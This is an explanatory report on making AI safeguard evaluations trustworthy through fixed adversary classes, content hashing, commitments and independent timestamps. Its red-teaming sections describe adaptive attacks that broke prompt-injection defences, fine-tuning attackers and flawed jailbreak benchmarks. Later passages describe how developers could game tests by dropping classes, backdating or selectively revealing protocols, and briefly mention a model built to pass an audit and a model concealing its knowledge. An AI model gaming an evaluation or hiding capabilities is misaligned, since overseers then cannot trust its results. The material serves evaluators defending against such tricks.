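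*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a small study, shows how evaluators can apply such rules. The researchers planned 15 combinations of method and subject, and one kept failing to run. Before the fifth try, they recorded a decision to count it as missing if it failed again. It did, and they left the gap in the results. They had also ruled out substituting a subgroup result for their registered analyses.

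### Why adding a class differs from removing one

A safeguard is "safe against all listed attackers" only if it is safe against every class on the list. Removing a class can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but adding one can only leave the result unchanged or turn a pass into a fail. Since a developer that wants a good result has nothing to gain by adding classes, the rule can allow additions freely.

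Suppose three of the four adversary classes have a true success rate of 2% and the fourth, fine-tuning attackers, has a rate of 19%. Under the registered rule, with a second look where needed, the safeguard almost never passes. If the developer may drop one class after seeing the results, the safeguard passes more than 90% of the time, because it then has to pass on any three classes instead of all four.

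The FDA makes the same distinction for drug trials. A sponsor must correct for testing several main outcomes if success on any one is enough, but not if the drug must succeed on all of them.

All this assumes a separate verdict for each class. With a pooled rate, a developer can benefit from adding weak attackers. In the example, 400 more novice attempts with four successes would bring the total to 58 of 1,200, or 4.8%, and the safeguard would pass at the 5% threshold. So an added class should never enter a pooled rate.

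Good systems are more likely to fail when every class must pass, so a developer that lists many classes needs more attempts. The FDA likewise recommends larger trials and does not accept looser standards for each outcome instead. The developer therefore has a reason to list as few classes as possible, which the rule does not prevent. An outside body, such as a regulator or a customer, could set a minimum list.

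### The worst observed rate tends to be too high

Reporting every class separately draws attention to the worst one, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose that 20 classes all have a true success rate of 3% and each makes 200 attempts. By chance, the highest observed rate will be about 5.4% on average. With four classes, it would be about 4.3%. A reader who treats the highest observed rate as the true rate for that class will overestimate the system's vulnerability.

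Fairness researchers have met the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that simple estimates of how much a model's performance differs between groups are too high on average. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warns that the size of this error depends on how researchers divide people into groups. For the same reason, the worst rate from a test with 20 narrow adversary classes isn't directly comparable with the worst rate from a test with four broad ones.

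One remedy is a multiplicity correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each class as the number of classes grows. In the example, a class fails at the first look with 17 or more successes in 200 attempts. A class with a true rate of exactly 5% has a 2.4% chance of reaching that limit. With 20 such classes, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 38%. Raising the limit to 21 successes lowers that chance to just over 2%.

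The other remedy is to identify the worst class in the first batch, run another 200 attempts in that class, and estimate its rate from the new attempts alone. These did not influence which class the evaluator chose, so the estimate has no upward bias. Either way, the evaluator should register the method, because otherwise a developer could demand a correction only after a bad result. Neither remedy would help the developer in the example much. Even with a correction for four classes, 38 successes in 200 attempts point to a true rate above 12%.

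### Attackers who adapt

Many security researchers would object to fixing the attackers at all, because real attackers study a defence and change their methods until something works. A frozen list of prompts may test little more than whether the developer has seen the list, since the developer can train a model to refuse every prompt on it without making the model much safer.

Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds.

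This is a strong argument against freezing prompts, but pre-registration doesn't require freezing them. The evaluator can freeze the adversary class, its budget and its search procedure, and let the attackers write whatever prompts they like. For automated search, the procedure includes the software version, the feedback it gets after each query, the number of rounds and how it chooses which inputs to develop further. For human attackers, it includes how the evaluator recruits them, what it tells them about the safeguard, how long they have and what they earn for a success.

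*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that OpenAI trained with a similarly specified attacker. The attacker may alter one tool response or a limited set of files, and may query the target only a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, but the attacker writes the text itself. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from the research centre TAIRC, recommends a similar approach for red teams generally, in which the target, the testers' authority and the standard of evidence are fixed and testers have broad freedom within those limits.

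Fixing the attacker's budget is harder to defend. Nasr and colleagues assume attackers with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. They don't regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. Someone deciding whether to release a model may reasonably care about the computing power required too, since most people can't run a cluster for a day. The evaluator could register automated search at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 queries as three separate classes. The claim would then cover attackers only up to the largest budget.

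A developer that knows a fixed search procedure in advance can train against it. An outside evaluator can commit to the procedure by registering a content hash of it, while keeping the details from the developer until testing ends. If the testers think of a better method halfway through, they should finish the registered procedure and then run the new one as an added class, so that the protocol never stops them from trying a promising attack.

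### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to compare versions of a safeguard even when attackers write new prompts for every test. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a trial's survival rate is an estimate for a wider population of patients. The prompts are a sample, so they can change between tests as long as the probability they estimate is defined the same way.

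Three things define the probability that an attack succeeds: the criterion for success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions, including attackers' resources and information. Researchers have called this combination a probabilistic threat model. An adversary class specifies the conditions and part of the goals, so changing the class between two tests also changes what they measure.

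The researchers then give two requirements that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence: comparing the two underlying probabilities must make sense for the claim in question. Nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. In the running example, automated search succeeded 4% of the time with 500 queries per attempt. If it succeeds 2% of the time against the next version of the safeguard with 100 queries per attempt, the developer cannot say that the new version has halved the risk.

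The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its probability. The choice of requests can undermine this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, but many of the prompts turned out to be harmless. Of ten prompts in the political activities category, the researchers judged that complying would clearly violate the relevant usage policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. High success rates on such prompts are not good evidence that a model is unsafe.

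Studies also differ in how they recognise a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming studies, which relied on earlier definitions, existing models, safety classifiers or human annotators. It also reproduces a keyword list from 2023 under which any reply containing "never" or "OpenAI" counts as a refusal, and so as a failed attack. Two studies could therefore test identical attackers and still report success rates that are not comparable.

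Even two classes within one test may not be comparable if the judge makes different errors on each. Some search software produces nonsense strings that can lead a model to give garbled replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judges may be more likely to mistake these replies for successes, and they recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Their formal framework leaves out fine-tuning and other attacks that need more than prompts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to them. They also exempt red-teaming that only aims to find examples of failure, since it produces no rate to compare.

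### Legitimate exclusions and who approves them

Some classes are impossible to test properly because a realistic attack might break the law, involve other people's systems or produce dangerous information. AISI notes that directly testing a model's ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, and that evaluators might use proxies instead, provided they check that the proxies are appropriate. In the running example, the evaluator could train the safeguard to protect a harmless secret and count how often attackers extract it. The report should then describe the class as tested by proxy, because the safeguard might protect the secret better or worse than it blocks real requests.

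Lack of access is a more difficult reason for leaving a class untested, because the developer often controls access. An outside evaluator cannot test the fine-tuning attackers without access to the fine-tuning service. If the verdict ignored untested classes, a developer could remove any class by refusing the access needed to test it. Under the rule, a developer that refuses access does not pass. The report should also state who withheld access and why. TAIRC's article similarly recommends that evaluators record undisclosed parts of a system as a limitation and never make assumptions about them.

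The person who approves an exclusion should ideally have no stake in the verdict and should not know how the class has performed so far. A safety board or a government body with the relevant expertise might approve exclusions of dangerous tests, and an independent lawyer might approve those made for legal reasons. The evaluator can send the approver the reason for the exclusion without the running totals. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. This process involved more scrutiny than approval by a single manager, but the company's own board still made the final decision.

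TAIRC's article recommends deciding beforehand who can halt a test once it has started and under what conditions, since testers may come across personal data or trigger something outside the test environment. Results obtained before a safety halt should still count. If the evaluator stops the fine-tuning attackers after 90 attempts because the replies are too dangerous to keep producing, and 17 attempts have already succeeded, the model has still failed against that class.

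## Content hashing: proving that a protocol has not changed

The rule against dropping an adversary class depends on a list that the developer wrote before testing. If the list is only a file on the developer's computer, they can delete the fine-tuning attackers after testing and present the shorter version as the original. Publishing the whole protocol beforehand would prevent this, but it may contain working attacks the developer has good reason to keep private. With a content hash, the developer can publish a short value computed from the file before testing, keep the file private, and prove later that it has not changed.

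### How a hash function works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of almost any size into a number of fixed length. A common choice is SHA-256, from NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It works as follows:

1. The software pads the file with a 1, some zeros and a record of the file's length, so that the total is a multiple of 512 bits.
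2. It cuts the padded file into blocks of 512 bits.
3. It starts with eight fixed 32-bit numbers, which are the same for every file.
4. It mixes the first block into these numbers in 64 steps, using simple operations such as adding numbers and rotating their bits. It then mixes the next block into the result, and so on.
5. After the last block, it joins the eight numbers into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits.

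A SHA-256 hash is 64 hexadecimal digits long, whether the file contains a one-line threshold or a huge model. Computing it requires no secret key, so anyone with the same file gets the same hash. Even a tiny change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't reveal how small the change was. For example, the hash of the single character "5" begins ef2d127d, and the hash of "7" begins 7902699b.

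There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash. Content hashing is secure only if nobody can find such files in practice.

### Two ways to swap a protocol

Suppose a developer honestly registers a 5% threshold, publishes the hash, and later wants to change the threshold to 7%. To do so undetected, it needs a different file with the same hash. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if finding such a file is infeasible. SHA-256 has a strength of 242 bits for a one-megabyte protocol, according to the formula in NIST's *Hash Functions*, so the search would take about 2²⁴² tries.

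A developer that plans to cheat from the beginning has an easier task, because it can write both protocols before publishing anything. It can vary the spacing and wording of each until a version of the 5% protocol has the same hash as a version of the 7% protocol. A hash function prevents this if it has collision resistance, which means that finding any two different files with the same hash is infeasible.

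A collision, meaning any two versions with the same hash, is easier to find than a match for one particular version, because each new version can match any of the earlier ones. Similarly, a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday, but you would need to meet 253 people for an even chance of finding one who shares yours. Finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, or about ten trillion years on a machine computing a billion billion hashes per second.

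### Binding and hiding

A published value that ties its author to a document without revealing it is a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

com = Commit(m; ρ),

where m is the message and ρ is a random string. In the running example, m is the protocol and ρ is the nonce. To open the commitment, the developer reveals both, and anyone can recompute com and compare it with the published value.

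A commitment should be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m. Readers of the evaluation need binding because it stops the developer from swapping protocols. The developer needs hiding if it wants to keep the protocol confidential until the test is over. Collision resistance makes the commitment binding, while hiding also depends on the nonce.

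### The 2008 election "prediction"

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that they had predicted the next president with a PlayStation 3. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, and published only its hash, computed with MD5, an older function with a 128-bit output. They promised to release the matching document after the election.

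Further down the same page, the researchers explained that they had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, and that all twelve had the same MD5 hash. The candidates included Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. After the election, the researchers could have released the correct file and thrown away the rest.

Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had found MD5 collisions in 2004, but the colliding inputs were random-looking strings, and many practitioners expected little practical harm. Stevens and colleagues used a more flexible method, the chosen-prefix collision. It starts with two files, which can have completely different contents, and computes a block of random-looking data to insert into each. The files then have the same hash as long as everything after the blocks is identical. Stevens and colleagues hid the blocks in an invisible image inside each PDF.

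They merged the files in pairs and then merged the pairs, which took eleven collisions for the twelve files. Each collision took less than two days on the console and an ordinary quad-core PC. No file contained any trace of the other candidates' names, so someone who examined only the released prediction would not have learned that there were eleven others.

A developer that used MD5 could do the same with protocols. One collision would give it a 5% version and a 7% version with the same hash. Covering all 128 combinations of scoring and analysis choices described earlier would take 127 collisions, or at most about eight months on the same equipment.

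Writing the protocol in plain text would make the inserted data harder to hide, but only slightly if the protocol includes attacks, because a block of random-looking characters would hardly stand out among the nonsense strings that some search software produces. It is safer to use a hash function for which nobody can find collisions.

SHA-256 still meets that standard. The best attacks work only on weakened versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a collision would take about 2⁵⁸ operations for 36 steps, which is practical, and about 2¹⁰⁴ for 38 steps, which is not. Its method doesn't give an effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

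Hash functions become less secure over time, however. NIST deprecated SHA-1, another older function, in 2011 and plans to complete the move away from it by the end of 2030. AI may speed up this weakening, although US agencies saw no immediate, general danger to cryptography from AI in December 2026, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A protocol should name the hash function it uses. An evaluator who wants extra protection can also publish a second hash from a different family, such as SHA3-256, so that anyone trying to cheat would need two files that collide under both functions.

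### Guessable content and the nonce

Suppose the developer publishes everything except the threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, and publishes only the hash of a file containing that number. Anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. If the published hash begins ef2d127d, the threshold is 5. Also hiding which of the four adversary classes count towards the verdict would hardly help. There are only 15 ways to choose at least one class, which makes 15 × 101 = 1,515 possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second.

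*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that even a secure hash hides content only if the content is too unpredictable to guess. A long protocol can still be guessed if it follows a public template and only a few numbers are unknown.

To prevent this, the developer adds a nonce, a random string of perhaps 256 bits, before hashing. Someone who wants to test whether the threshold is 5 then has to guess the nonce too, which is infeasible. The developer keeps the nonce secret until it reveals the file, then publishes both. If it loses the nonce, it can't open the commitment, and readers should treat this as a refusal to open it.

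The file also needs to mark where the threshold ends and the nonce begins. If the developer writes the nonce directly after the threshold, a file that begins "50c1" could mean a threshold of 5 with a nonce beginning "0c1", or a threshold of 50 with a nonce beginning "c1". The developer could later claim either threshold for the same hash without finding a collision. Putting the two values on separate, labelled lines removes the ambiguity.

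### Commit and reveal in the running example

The developer first collects every file that could affect the verdict. The table shows what each file fixes and what the developer could change if it left that file out.

| File | What it fixes | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, identified by a hash of its weights | Test a more cautious model than the one it sells |
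| System settings | Standing instructions, randomness setting, safety filters | Switch on an extra filter for the test |
| Adversary classes | The four classes, with their access and budgets | Drop the fine-tuning attackers |
| Attack code or search procedure | Search software, instructions to human attackers, list of requests | Use a weaker search |
| Judge and its prompt | The definition of success and the readers' instructions, or a judge model's version and prompt | Count fewer replies as successes |
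| Decision rule | Separate limits for each class, two looks at the results | Raise the threshold from 5% to 7% |
| Analysis script | The code that counts attempts and applies the limits | Change how crashed runs count |

The first row can be difficult for an outside evaluator. A product name such as "latest" may refer to different weights from month to month, and an evaluator with only API access can't hash the weights. The developer has to supply the hash, and the evaluator has to either trust it or get access to the weights to check it.

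The last row is included because code can depart from the decision rule written in the protocol. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured how language models lose track of information over hundreds of steps, and sealed some of the rules beforehand. One rule set a cut-off at "the median", but the analysis used only the whole-number part, so a median of 31.5 became 31. Serval reported the difference, which changed none of the verdicts. If the script had also been sealed, readers would have known from the start which version applied.

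The developer then follows these steps:

1. It puts each file into a canonical form, a single agreed way of storing the same content.
2. It adds a separate nonce to each file and hashes the file.
3. It writes the file names and their hashes in a list, in alphabetical order, and hashes the list.
4. It publishes the hash of the list, along with the name of the hash function.
5. After the test, it reveals the list, the files and the nonces.
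6. A reader hashes each file, compares the results with the list, hashes the list, and compares that with the value published before the test.

A hash depends on the bytes in a file, and the same text can be stored as different bytes. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where a Mac uses one. Two settings files can contain the same settings in a different order, and a PDF or zip archive may record when it was saved. A developer could open its protocol in a new editor, save it without changing a word, and find that the hash no longer matches. The protocol should therefore specify a canonical form, with one text encoding, one kind of line ending, a fixed order for settings and no embedded dates. It is also wise to keep an untouched copy of the original files.

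Listing a separate hash for each file lets the developer publish the decision rule immediately and the attack code a year later, and readers can check each file when it appears. Hashing one large archive would be simpler, but the developer would have to reveal everything at once. Imamura uses a similar arrangement to audit secret software in a protected part of a processor. The auditing program hashes each private input, combines the hashes with the verdict and the public audit settings, and hashes the result. The settings include the prompts of any AI model that helps with the audit.

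Each file needs its own nonce because the list becomes public as soon as the developer reveals the first file. If the whole list shared a single nonce, anyone could then guess a short file from its hash.

If the developer later publishes a version without the fine-tuning attackers, the hash of the adversary-class file no longer matches its entry in the list. The developer can't update the entry to match, because that would change the hash of the list. The reader can see which file changed, but not what the original contained unless the developer reveals it.

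### Test material that nobody should publish

Some of the files in the example should never become public. The fine-tuning examples could help others remove the safeguard from a similar model. The list of requests has to stay secret at least until the test, so the developer can't train against it.

An outside evaluator can publish a commitment to this material and later open it only to an examiner, such as a government institute with suitable security. The examiner checks the hash and reports whether the material fits its public description. The public has to trust the examiner, which is a weakness, but because the examiner only has to compare files with a description, its report is easier to trust than a developer's verdict on its own model.

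The order in which the two sides commit also matters. Luck and colleagues studied audits in which a company commits to a secret model and then proves, without revealing it, that the model passes a test. A company that knew the test data beforehand could craft training data to suit it. One such model passed with more than 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The commitment prevented the company from switching models afterwards, but the model had already been built for the test. The researchers found that six of nine recent proposals for such audits were at least partly vulnerable.

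Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. In the example, the evaluator would commit to its list of requests, the developer would commit to the model, and the evaluator would use the requests only after both commitments. The first commitment stops the evaluator from choosing requests to suit a particular model, and the second stops the developer from adapting the model to the requests. Once the developer has seen the requests, the evaluator needs new ones for the next test.

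### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) made an earlier proposal to use hashes so that developers could check whether their models knew sensitive facts about subjects such as biological weapons. An ordinary benchmark on these subjects would amount to a handbook, because it publishes the correct answers with the questions. A hashmark instead publishes the questions in plain text and only the hashes of the answers.

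Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts return hashed answers or leave blanks. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or whose hashed answers differ, and publishes the rest. The auditor never needs to see an answer. A developer can then ask its model the questions, hash the replies and count the matches.

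Developers must be able to hash a candidate answer themselves, so a secret nonce wouldn't work. Bricman instead adds the question to the answer before hashing. This prevents an attacker from using one table of hashed answers for every question, but it doesn't stop anyone from guessing the answer to a particular question.

The main defence against guessing is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings Bricman suggests, one processor core computes about one hash per minute. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take one core about a week, but 1,000 rented cores could do it in ten minutes. An attacker can also ask a language model to rank the likely answers. If the right one is among the first hundred, a single core will find it in less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges this and aims only to make the search hard enough that attackers prefer other sources.

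The answers must also match exactly. If the answer to a hashmark question is the standard name of a chemical, a correct synonym or a misspelling counts as wrong. The method couldn't score the running example, in which two people decide whether a reply gives usable help, because thousands of different replies could qualify.

Bricman lists other problems that hashing doesn't solve. A developer can lie about its score, and a model may conceal its knowledge. The published questions may draw attention to dangerous subjects, and hiding the answers may make people more eager to find them. Adding harmless decoy questions would spread attackers' efforts more thinly, but would also make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% and get every dangerous one wrong. Hashmarks are therefore most useful to developers who sincerely want to know what their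 models can do.

### What a matching hash proves

If the hashes match and the function is sound, the revealed file is the same as the one the developer hashed. A match does not show that the plan is good. A protocol that allowed a safeguard to pass with a 60% attack success rate could be hashed just as well as a strict one. Serval's sealed plan specified a statistical test for independent groups, even though the experiment used the same random seeds in both groups. Sealing the plan did not correct this mistake. Serval disclosed it, and the finding held under the correct test.

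A reader also cannot tell from the hash whether the evaluator followed the plan. A developer can register a plan for 200 fine-tuning attempts, make only 20, and still reveal a file that matches the hash.

The hash also doesn't show when the protocol was written. A developer could run the test, see the 38 successes by fine-tuning attackers, then write a protocol with three adversary classes and hash it. The hash would be valid, and only independent evidence of when it first existed could show that the protocol was written after the test.

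## Public posting and independent timestamps

A developer that writes its protocol after the test can backdate the file. A file's date comes from the clock of the computer that saved it, and anyone can set that clock back before saving.

To rule this out, someone other than the developer has to receive the hash before the test and record when it arrived. An independent timestamp is third-party evidence that a document or hash existed by a given time.

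### Dates that the evaluator controls

Many evaluators keep their protocols in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, and cite its history as proof of timing. Each saved version, called a commit, has a hash computed from its content, its date and the previous commit's hash, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. But an author can enter any date and recalculate the whole history in seconds on their own computer. The hashes therefore help prove timing only if someone else kept a copy of the history, or at least the latest hash, before the results came in.

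In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has completed its task. They call several of their tests preregistered but explain that this refers to documents on their own machines. The earliest documents, from 2 October 2026, had only dates, but from the next day the researchers also locked each new one with a SHA-256 hash. They state that these dates and hashes document a workflow and are not an independent timestamp.

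Two of the paper's four main locked tests failed, and the paper reports both failures. Someone backdating a plan would have little reason to include a test that had already failed, so the failures are evidence that those tests were planned in advance. They are weaker evidence that the tests that passed were also planned in advance.

For one series of experiments in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) committed the rules at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026 and started the run 18 seconds later. To link the run to those rules, the testing software logged the commit's hash and a flag confirming that there were no unsaved changes. Bronder argues that faking this order would require fabricating the records of runs that lasted hours and used millions of tokens.

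That seems too strong, because a cheat could keep the genuine transcripts and edit only the lines at the top of the log that name the commit and the time. Bronder acknowledges that authors control commit dates and that no outside registry held the plans, and intends to add cryptographic timestamps and third-party registration to the next series. The paper also discloses that Bronder drafted the rules for the first series during its run, though before reading any of the results, and that the log of a smaller run carries a flag for unsaved changes.

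### Witnesses outside the evaluator's control

Research registries are the most familiar source of independent timestamps. The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, and AsPredicted, run by a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, both store the plan and record when it was submitted. Readers have to trust the operator's clock and database, but they get a readable document instead of a hash. OSF lets authors embargo a plan for up to four years, and AsPredicted lets them keep it private indefinitely.

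Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, can provide the independent timestamp that a Git history lacks. Anyone can ask it to copy a public repository, and it records when it made the copy. If a copy made before the test contains the protocol, the protocol existed before the test, whatever date the commit carries. The archive's identifiers, like most of Git's, rely on the older hash function SHA-1, so it is sensible to include a SHA-256 hash of the protocol in the repository too.

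An evaluator that wants to keep its protocol private can use a timestamp authority. RFC 3161, an internet standard, describes the exchange:

1. The evaluator sends the authority a hash of the protocol.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs the two together.
3. The evaluator keeps the signed token.
4. A reader later hashes the protocol, compares the result with the token, and checks the signature against the authority's certificate.

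The timestamping authority never sees the protocol. But a dishonest authority, or a thief with its signing key, could issue a token with a past date. Outsiders might never notice, because authorities don't have to publish the tokens they issue. Getting tokens from two unrelated authorities reduces this risk.

Rekor, a public transparency log run by the Sigstore project, accepts new entries but is designed so that nobody can remove or alter old ones unnoticed. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which it signs. This signed value, called a checkpoint, depends on every entry. To prove that a protocol's hash is in the log, the log's operator supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the hash in the checkpoint, at most 27 in a log of 77 million entries. If the operator later changed an old entry, anyone who had kept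 an earlier checkpoint could show that the new log did not continue the old one. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare checkpoints.

A transparency log proves that an entry is present and in what order it arrived. The current version of Rekor, one such log, relies on a separate timestamp authority for the date and time.

Bitcoin's public ledger removes the need to trust any one organisation. In a 2014 blog post, *Proof of prespecified endpoints in medical research with the bitcoin blockchain*, Benjamin Carlisle proposed using the ledger for drug trials. A researcher hashes a file listing the trial's planned outcomes, uses the hash as the private key of a Bitcoin account, and sends a small payment to its address. Readers can later hash the file, derive the same address and look up the payment. If the researcher has changed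 even one outcome, readers get a different address, with no payment. Greg Irving and John Holden demonstrated essentially the same method on the protocol of a real trial in *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science* (2016).

Backdating such a payment would mean redoing the computing work behind every later block of the ledger, which is prohibitively expensive. The recorded time can be wrong by an hour or two, but this rarely matters for an evaluation. Newer services combine many hashes and write a single value to the ledger, so the proof isn't complete immediately. The *prereg* package on PyPI, a small tool for freezing a research plan, lists a new timestamp as pending until the user runs another command to complete it.

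| Witness | What it proves | Whom a reader must trust | Whether a reader can see the evaluator's other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own files or Git history | Very little about timing | The evaluator | No |
| OSF or AsPredicted | The registry held the full text by a given time | The registry's operator | Only the public ones |
| Software Heritage | A public repository contained the file when the archive copied it | The archive's operator | Only those in public repositories |
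| RFC 3161 authority | The hash existed by a given time | The authority's clock and its care of its signing key | No |
| Rekor | The hash is in a list that nobody has altered since | The log's operator, unless others compare checkpoints | Yes, but only as hashes, and possibly under many different keys |
| Bitcoin | The hash existed by about the time of a given block | No single organisation | Not in practice |

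For most evaluations, any of the outside witnesses can establish timing well enough, because a developer is unlikely to bribe a timestamp authority to pass a safety test. The last column matters more because it shows whether readers can find out about protocols that the developer would rather not mention.

### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format that combines several of these witnesses for AI evaluations. In August 2026 its author, Cüneyt Öztürk, was asking for up to $25,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and his Estonian company, Falsify OÜ, sells a service based on the format. His statements about how much evaluators need PRML therefore deserve some caution. The technical facts are easier to check because the specification and code are public.

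The evaluator starts by filling in a short text file, the manifest, which has nine required fields. In the running example, a manifest for the pooled attack success rate would look like this:

| Field | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The edition of PRML | 0.1 |
| Claim identifier | A unique code for this claim | Generated by the software |
| Creation time | When the evaluator says it wrote the manifest | The day before testing |
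| Metric | What the test measures | Attack success rate |
| Comparator | How to compare the result with the threshold | Less than |
| Threshold | The result needed to pass | 0.05 |
| Dataset | The name and hash of the test data | The list of requests |
| Seed | The number that fixes the software's random choices | 42 |
| Producer | Who makes the claim | The developer |

The software puts the manifest into a canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash. After the test, the evaluator enters the result, and the software returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. If the manifest is unchanged, a pooled rate below 0.05 returns PASS and a rate of 0.0675 returns FAIL. If the developer first raises the threshold to 0.07, the hash no longer matches and the software returns TAMPERED. Each outcome has its own numerical code, so a company can set its systems to block a release automatically unless the test passes.

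However, the developer enters the result manually. It could enter 0.027, the rate without the fine-tuning attackers, and the software would return PASS, because the manifest has no field for adversary classes. The manifest's nine fields are also too few for the example's decision rule, which has separate limits for four classes and a second look. The developer could write one manifest per class, but it could then fail to mention one or more of the four. According to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a future version may cover whole sets of claims and include a defence against such omissions.

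Only the evaluator vouches for the manifest's creation time, so PRML can also obtain outside evidence. One command posts the manifest to a public registry and returns a receipt with an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Rekor entry. Readers can check the receipt on their own computers without trusting the registry. In an example on PyPI, the software confirms that a manifest existed no later than 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026. Its output includes a note that this does not show that the run happened afterwards or that any reported result is true.

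### The missing link to the run

A timestamp shows that a protocol existed by a certain date, but not that the test was run after that date. A developer could finish testing on Monday, write a protocol to suit the results on Tuesday and get a genuine timestamp on Wednesday. Öztürk describes this on Manifund as PRML's main remaining technical gap, and budgets $13,000 of a $30,000 plan to close it. The version released in November 2026 adds commands for linking a manifest to a run, but its documentation still includes the same warning about receipts.

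One solution is to make the test depend on something nobody could have known when the evaluator registered the protocol. Suppose the protocol in the example contains 1,000 requests and a rule for using the next day's lottery numbers to pick the 200 that each class will attack. A run on exactly those 200 must have happened after the draw, unless the developer had already attacked all 1,000 and kept the matching results. As a simpler safeguard, the p-hacking study mentioned earlier tested only models that did not exist when the researchers registered their plan. Hardware that signs a record of what it has run could also help.

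None of these methods rules out an earlier practice run. The developer can test the safeguard privately, learn roughly what to expect, then register a protocol and repeat the test. Carro and colleagues suggest that public feedback makes it harder to register a study that has already taken place. If a regulator or review board asks for a small change to the plan, a finished study no longer fits it. In the running example, a reviewer might ask for 1,200 training examples per fine-tuning attempt instead of 1,000. A developer that hasn't started could easily agree, while one that has finished the test would have to repeat it. This only works if someone reviews the plan before accepting it, so a timestamp alone isn't enough.

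### PRML's own record

Öztürk has applied the format to his own work. *Lock #2*, which he published as sk8ordie84 (2026) in May 2026, reports on a public commitment that at least three independent contributors would engage with the draft of PRML's next version within two weeks. None did, and the registry showed the failure. Two days before the deadline, he had also corrected a program that counted eight producers in the registry when there were only two. The correction was reasonable, but it changed the counting code and left the manifest and its hash untouched, so the verifier could not have detected it. For the same reason, the verifier could not detect that a developer had changed its scoring program.

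A later test, in October 2026, examined SynthID-Text, a method for marking text as AI-generated. The project fixed and timestamped six criteria before the main run, then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them.

The format has had little outside scrutiny. Öztürk wrote all four of its reference programs, with heavy use of AI coding assistants. The programs agree with each other, but as he points out in Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, they are one person's work. He is seeking funds for a reviewer to check, among other things, whether someone could open a sealed commitment as two different documents. If that were possible, a seal would not prove which document had been committed to, so evaluators who need to keep a protocol secret should wait for the review or use a simpler, better-tested method.

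The strongest objection to PRML that Öztürk reports came from an assurance firm, which told him its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. When a customer and a developer have both signed a plan, each has a copy, so neither can easily rewrite it. An independent timestamp is more useful to readers who were not involved in the agreement, such as regulators or members of the public. Öztürk has said he will stop developing PRML beyond basic maintenance unless someone requires it, pays for it or builds it into a testing framework by 1 February 2027.

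### Registering 32 protocols and revealing one

None of the witnesses described so far can prevent selective disclosure, which means registering or running several evaluations and showing only the favourable ones. Suppose the developer in the example hasn't decided on five details, such as the threshold and the treatment of crashed runs, and each has two reasonable options. That gives 2⁵, or 32, possible protocols. The developer writes all of them, adds a separate nonce to each, and timestamps the 32 hashes the day before the test. It then runs the test once and reveals a protocol under which the safeguard passes.

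A developer can timestamp the hashes of many variant plans, then reveal only the plan that suits its results. The hash will match, the timestamp will be genuine and the analysis will follow the plan exactly. Unlike the researchers who "predicted" the 2008 election, the developer doesn't need hash collisions, because it can hide its other hashes. A computer can generate the variants and request the timestamps in minutes.

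A developer can also run a separate test for each protocol. If it runs 32 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a wrong pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 81%.

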